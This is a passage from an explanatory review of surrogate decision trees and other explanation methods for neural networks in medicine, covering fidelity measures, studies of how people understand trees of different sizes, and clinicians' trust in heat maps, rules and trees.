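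The scores describe the leaf's formula exactly, but they depend on where each attribute's scale starts. If x is recorded as its distance above 2, the same patient's x becomes 1 and the formula becomes 3x + y − 3. The contribution of x drops from 9 to 3, although the network's answer is the same. Monke and colleagues present their scores as a ground truth for judging other methods, but acknowledge that "importance" has more than one meaning. A researcher who used the scores to choose attributes for a small tree would also face the earlier problems with duplicates and combinations.

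### Trees fitted around one patient

A tree should match the network more easily if it only has to do so for patients similar to a given one. LIME, a popular method based on this idea, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the network on them, and fits a simple model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model is usually a weighted sum, but it can be a tree.

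In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) tested this on eight data sets, using a network with four hidden layers of 512, 256, 128 and 64 units. They measured fidelity on the altered copies by R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. The table gives five of the eight results.

| Data set | Weighted sum | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
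|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Wine varieties | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Californian house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |

Ordinary trees scored between 0.395 and 0.890 across the eight data sets. Even near a single case, they often missed much of the variation in the network's output. On two data sets, including diabetes progression, a weighted sum did much better than the tree.

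Bouyahia and Kalogeratos then varied the number of hidden layers. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once the network had two or three hidden layers. The weighted sums did worse, with R² often below 0.2 from three layers onwards. The researchers attribute this to deeper networks having more complicated boundaries between classes, which simple splits can't reproduce.

The trend is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The network in the main experiment had four hidden layers, yet no weighted sum scored below 0.243. This fits poorly with the claim that scores often fall below 0.2 in networks with three or more layers. Differences between the networks other than depth may have contributed.

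R² can also exaggerate the mismatch between a tree and the network. If the network's output near a patient varies only between 0.98 and 1.00, a tree that always outputs 0.99 might have an R² of about 0, yet it is never off by more than 0.01 and always gives the same diagnosis as the network.

The neural decision trees in the last column had higher fidelity than ordinary trees on all eight data sets. They start as ordinary trees, but gradual tests replace the yes-or-no ones, so a heart rate just above a threshold counts as partly above and partly below it. Further training then adjusts the trees to match the network. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that a reader can still trace a path to a leaf. But several leaves can contribute to the same answer, so a single path no longer explains all of it.

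### The best tree under a height limit

Sometimes a small tree has low fidelity because the program that built it chose one test at a time. Vidal and Ferry describe programs that optimise the whole tree at once. One formulation fixes the height, assigns each case a route through the tree, and maximises the number of cases that reach a leaf with the right label. If we replace the true labels with a network's outputs, the same program finds the tree with the highest fidelity for that height. Vidal and Ferry suggest this use but don't report an experiment with it.

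Proving that a tree is the best possible would be useful even when its fidelity is low. Suppose an ordinary program finds a tree of height 3 that agrees with a network on 80% of cases. If the best possible tree of that height reaches 92%, the program missed a much better tree. If the best reaches only 81%, the researcher must allow a taller tree or supply other attributes to do better. The proof applies only to the cases used in the search.

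Such a program could replace the tree builder in Equation 11 of the eating study. The search becomes much slower with more attributes and possible thresholds, so a saliency ranking might still be useful for shortlisting attributes.

Exact conversion of a forest can keep the tests readable, because a forest already tests one attribute at a time. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree with the same output as a given forest on every possible input. Applying it to the boosted forests that Safak and colleagues and Hasnat and colleagues approximated would raise fidelity to 100%. But the search is NP-hard, and even the smallest exact tree may be too large for a clinician to read. Limiting the conversion to regions that contain real patients makes the task easier, but the guarantee of identical output would no longer cover a patient outside those regions.

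## What tree size and explanations do to people's understanding and decisions

A tree that is too large to read in full can still be easy to use for one patient. With yes-or-no tests, a tree of height h has up to 2ʰ leaves and 2ʰ − 1 tests, but classifying one patient takes at most h tests.

| Height | Most leaves | Most tests in the whole tree | Most tests for one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
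| 4 | 16 | 15 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 63 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 20 |

A doctor deciding about one patient needs to read only the path (the last column), but one who wants to know whether the model makes medical sense in general has to read every test in the tree.

Real trees usually stay well below these maximums. A tree of height 6 can have as few as seven leaves if every test sends some cases straight to a leaf. In *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, Di Castro and Bertini (2019) grew trees to copy several models, including a neural network trained on credit-risk data. The leaf counts below are calculated from the total number of boxes they report for each tree.

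| Height limit | Leaves | Most leaves possible | Fidelity to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 51 | 64 | 94.2% |
| 8 | 102 | 256 | 97.7% |
| 10 | 146 | 1,024 | 99.3% |
| 12 | 160 | 4,096 | 99.9% |
| 14 | 163 | 16,384 | 100.0% |

Increasing the tree's height from 6 to 14 more than triples the number of leaves and adds 5.8 points of fidelity. Di Castro and Bertini describe no held-out cases, so part of that gain may come from memorising the training cases. Even the smallest of these trees has 50 tests, which is a lot for anyone to check.

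Another option is to shorten the path and leave the model large. Zhang, Santolucito and Piskac (2020), in *Succinct Explanations with Cascading Decision Trees*, train a series of small trees. The first tree flags the positive cases it can identify with few tests. The program removes the cases that tree got right from the training data, trains a second tree on the rest, and so on. If the third tree is the first to flag a patient, the doctor sees only the path through that tree. This path is logically sufficient for the positive result, because changing the patient's other attributes could at most cause an earlier tree to flag the patient too.

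In the trees built by Zhang, Santolucito and Piskac, the paths for positive cases were 40.8% shorter than in ordinary trees. But a patient whom no tree flags gets no short explanation, and a doctor who wants to check the whole model has to read several trees. The researchers trained the trees on true labels and did not test whether readers found the shorter paths easier.

### How people cope with larger trees

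In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues asked business students who had never used such models to classify a case, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and judge whether two models were equivalent. The students did best with decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case. Larger models made them less accurate and less confident.

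In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied trees in more detail. Their 69 participants were data-mining experts, other IT specialists and students, and 52 answered all 98 questions. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds, so participants needed no specialist knowledge.

| Task | Average time per question | Wrong answers |
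|---|---|---|
| Classify one animal | 17.8 seconds | 2.4% |
| Say which attributes would have to change to put the animal in another class | 27.3 seconds | 12.3% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 seconds | 4.0% |
| Find an unusual property within a class, such as birds that don't fly | 25.9 seconds | 27.2% |

People rarely made mistakes when they followed one path through the tree. They made far more when they had to search it for something odd, which is roughly what a doctor does when looking for a bad rule. Experience also mattered most on these search questions, where experts got 11% wrong and students 36%. The two groups did equally well at checking statements.

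The depth of the leaf that a question required had the strongest influence on time and perceived difficulty. When participants classified animals, one more level made them significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons, and they rated the question as harder in 16 of 18. The extra level didn't make them less accurate in this task, and in the other tasks accuracy tended to fall with depth, but not significantly.

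How hard a whole tree was to understand was more closely related to its number of leaves than to its height. Participants rated the difficulty of 11 trees, and the average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with height. When they compared two nine-leaf trees, one of height 2 and the other of height 4, they found them about equally clear. A height limit like the one in the eating study therefore controls path length well but the difficulty of the whole tree only loosely, so it would be useful to limit the number of leaves too.

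Piltaver and colleagues also propose adding up the depths of all the leaves, weighting each by the leaf's importance. If each weight is the share of patients who reach that leaf, the result is the average path length that Wu and colleagues penalised. A tree scores well on this measure if the most common cases reach a leaf near the top.

Participants valued clear names almost as much as a smaller tree. On a scale from −3 to 3, they preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92 points, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. Each figure comes from a single comparison, so the sizes are uncertain. Still, rewriting a test such as "diff_min(T,ST)" in words that a cardiologist would use may be one of the easiest ways to improve the printed trees in the eating study.

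### When the harder explanation works better

A pilot experiment in *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) compared trees with ordinary LIME explanations, which give each part of a picture a weight. Eight people, six with a background in machine learning, saw pictures that each contained three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. They had to work out how one object's presence affected an image network's confidence that another was there. For each picture, they used either a tree of height 3 covering six possible labels or six separate LIME explanations.

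The participants answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree, yet all of them rated it difficult or very difficult to use and rated LIME easy or very easy. Eight people are too few to settle which method is better, but the result is a good reason not to judge an explanation only by how easy people say it is.

Di Castro and Bertini tested their surrogate trees on five students with extensive machine-learning experience. All five read the rules of a small practice tree correctly. They then explored the credit-risk tree freely, and two spent almost an hour on it. They drew "many significant conclusions", but the study had no comparison group and reported no error rates for this part. It also had no participants outside machine learning, although the tool is partly meant for doctors and other specialists.

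*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* used trees to train people to recognise cases of suspected cancer that needed further tests, and found that people's understanding correlated with characteristics of the tree. The researchers then built a model that predicts how well people will understand a given tree, and used it to choose between trees. In further experiments on Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, choosing trees this way significantly improved both people's understanding and their classifications.

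None of these experiments supports a particular limit on height or leaves. Piltaver and colleagues found that people slowed down gradually as trees grew, with no point at which trees suddenly became unreadable, and they warn against applying their results to large trees. The range they tested includes a full tree of height 3, which has 8 leaves, but not one of height 4, which has 16. The eating study's two printed trees, with 15 tests each, are therefore outside it. Wu and colleagues' suggestion that a person can manage paths of up to about 10 tests is a judgement, not an experimental result. Doctors also know the attributes better than most of these participants, but have less practice with trees and often less time.

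### Heat maps and clinicians' diagnoses

There is much more research on how clinicians respond to heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. In 37, the explanation was a heat map or another kind of importance score. Thirty-three of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers considered most of the 51 to be at high risk of bias.

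Clinicians usually liked the explanations. Of the 33 studies that measured understanding directly, 25 found a benefit, as did 24 of 33 for trust and 23 of 34 for diagnostic decisions. But only six studies directly tested safety, meaning whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of them found a benefit and two found harm.

In one of the more rigorous experiments, by Jin and colleagues (2024), 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours in 25 brain scans. They judged each scan first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map. The second increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the explanations prompted were wrong.

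These figures imply that the heat maps changed very few decisions. If each change either corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong, a gain of 0.8 points means that the surgeons changed about 2% of their answers, or roughly 18 out of 875, with 12 or 13 corrected and 5 or 6 made wrong. Some of those changes might have happened without the heat maps, because the surgeons were looking at each scan for the third time.

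Other studies in the review were less favourable. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions. They understood the more detailed explanations less well than the simplest one and made less accurate diagnoses with them. Carlile and colleagues (2020) tested Grad-CAM in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians used it while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. They did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was accurate.

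Clinicians may also misjudge whether they have understood. In a study of 27 eye specialists, participants often rated their understanding higher than it actually was. This fits the pilot result for LIME and weakens the evidence from surveys, which make up a large part of this literature.

Ud Din and colleagues found more promising results for explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives. In one small study, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and their sense of when to trust the AI. A tree could support a similar comparison by showing the patient's path next to the nearest path that leads to the opposite answer, but no study in the review tested this.

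### Trees and rules in clinicians' hands

The review by Ud Din and colleagues contains very little evidence on trees. Its main classification lists one rule-based study out of 51. A more detailed list of methods includes two studies with if-then rules and one with trees, but Ud Din and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about these studies. The review covers only imaging, so it excludes studies of ECG signals.

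In the study with trees, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians judged whether COVID-19 patients needed to stay in hospital. Half worked in emergency medicine and half in infectious diseases. For each patient, they saw a boosted forest's prediction and two explanations of it: a list of Shapley values and a decision tree fitted around that patient. They also saw a Bayesian network, a separate model that makes its own prediction. The trees gave the same prediction as the forest for 48 of the 50 patients.

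Unlike the ECG technicians in the eating study, these clinicians did not generally prefer trees. The infectious-disease specialists chose the Shapley values in 72% of cases. The emergency doctors were more evenly divided, with 44% for Shapley values and 36% for trees. One emergency doctor said the trees resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Bergomi and colleagues timed two clinicians, and both averaged 17 seconds on the Shapley values and over 30 on the tree.

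The clinicians agreed with the AI in 86% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Ud Din and colleagues describe the 86% as the rate for the wrong predictions, but it covers all the cases. The clinicians made 100 judgements, 50 of them on wrong predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

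This doesn't show that the trees misled anyone. The clinicians gave their verdict only after seeing all the explanations, and no group worked without them. Every clinician also saw five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, which may have built up trust. A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic. Some of these patients were borderline, so agreeing with the AI may have been reasonable. The study does show that readable explanations, including trees with 96% fidelity, did not lead clinicians to reject most of the wrong predictions.

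Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, tested explanations of a neural network that predicts which hospital patients are likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic high-risk patients with three kinds of explanation: importance scores, a changed version of the patient's data that would lower the risk, and an if-then rule. The rules had two to six conditions and resembled a single path through a tree. One required a respiratory rate above 20, a heart rate above 92, raised blood lactate and extra oxygen.

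| Agreement, from −2 to 2 | Importance scores | Changed data | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Importance scores did best on all three statements, and rules did about as well as the changed data. The differences were statistically significant but small. When participants rated each kind of explanation again at the end, they found rules about as easy to understand as importance scores (0.82 against 0.85).

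Given a choice, 32 of 38 participants wanted a rule to show only the few most important conditions, not the full list. But shortening a rule can make it less faithful to the network. The program that wrote the rules searches for conditions that together are enough to keep the predicted risk high, so if a designer drops one, the rest may no longer be enough. A doctor could then see a patient who fits the shortened rule but whose predicted risk is low.

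Brown and colleagues relied mostly on participants' self-reports. They also asked participants to rank the measurements that mattered most for each patient, and an explanation changed the position of 0.68 measurements on average. They did not test whether participants could spot wrong predictions, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was justified.

### Catching a bad rule, or trusting a bad tree

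The main argument for readable trees in medicine is that a doctor can notice a rule that makes no sense. For example, Di Castro and Bertini cite a medical model in which experts found a major fault once they had a readable version. Two other examples are the apparently backwards heart-disease rule from Lotfian Delouee and colleagues and the tree that puzzled Wu and colleagues' sepsis specialist. A heat map could not have revealed any of these errors because it doesn't state rules.

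In each of these examples, though, the rule contradicted medical knowledge and somebody had time to examine it. A sensible rule can still give the wrong answer for a particular patient, and a doctor who reads only that patient's path through the tree will find nothing in it to object to.

An unfaithful tree can mislead doctors about the network in two ways. They may reject the network because of a strange rule that only the tree uses. More dangerously, they may approve a network that has a fault. Suppose a network wrongly labels every patient with a pacemaker as low-risk, and these patients make up 2% of the total. A small tree with no test for pacemakers can still have a fidelity of 98%. A cardiologist could read the whole tree, find every rule reasonable and approve the network without learning about the fault.

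Bergomi and colleagues use the term "white box paradox" for the possibility that a persuasive explanation makes people trust an AI that is wrong. The evidence that this happens with heat maps is mixed, and there is hardly any for trees. None of these studies gave clinicians a tree that the researchers knew was unfaithful.

A trial could test this by randomly assigning clinicians to three groups. The first would see only the network's prediction. The second would also see a high-fidelity tree, and the third would see the prediction with a low-fidelity tree that was equally short and plausible. All three groups would judge the same patients, including some the network had misclassified. If the second and third groups accepted the network's mistakes equally often, and more often than the first, the trees would be increasing clinicians' trust because they are readable, whether or not they describe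 the network accurately.
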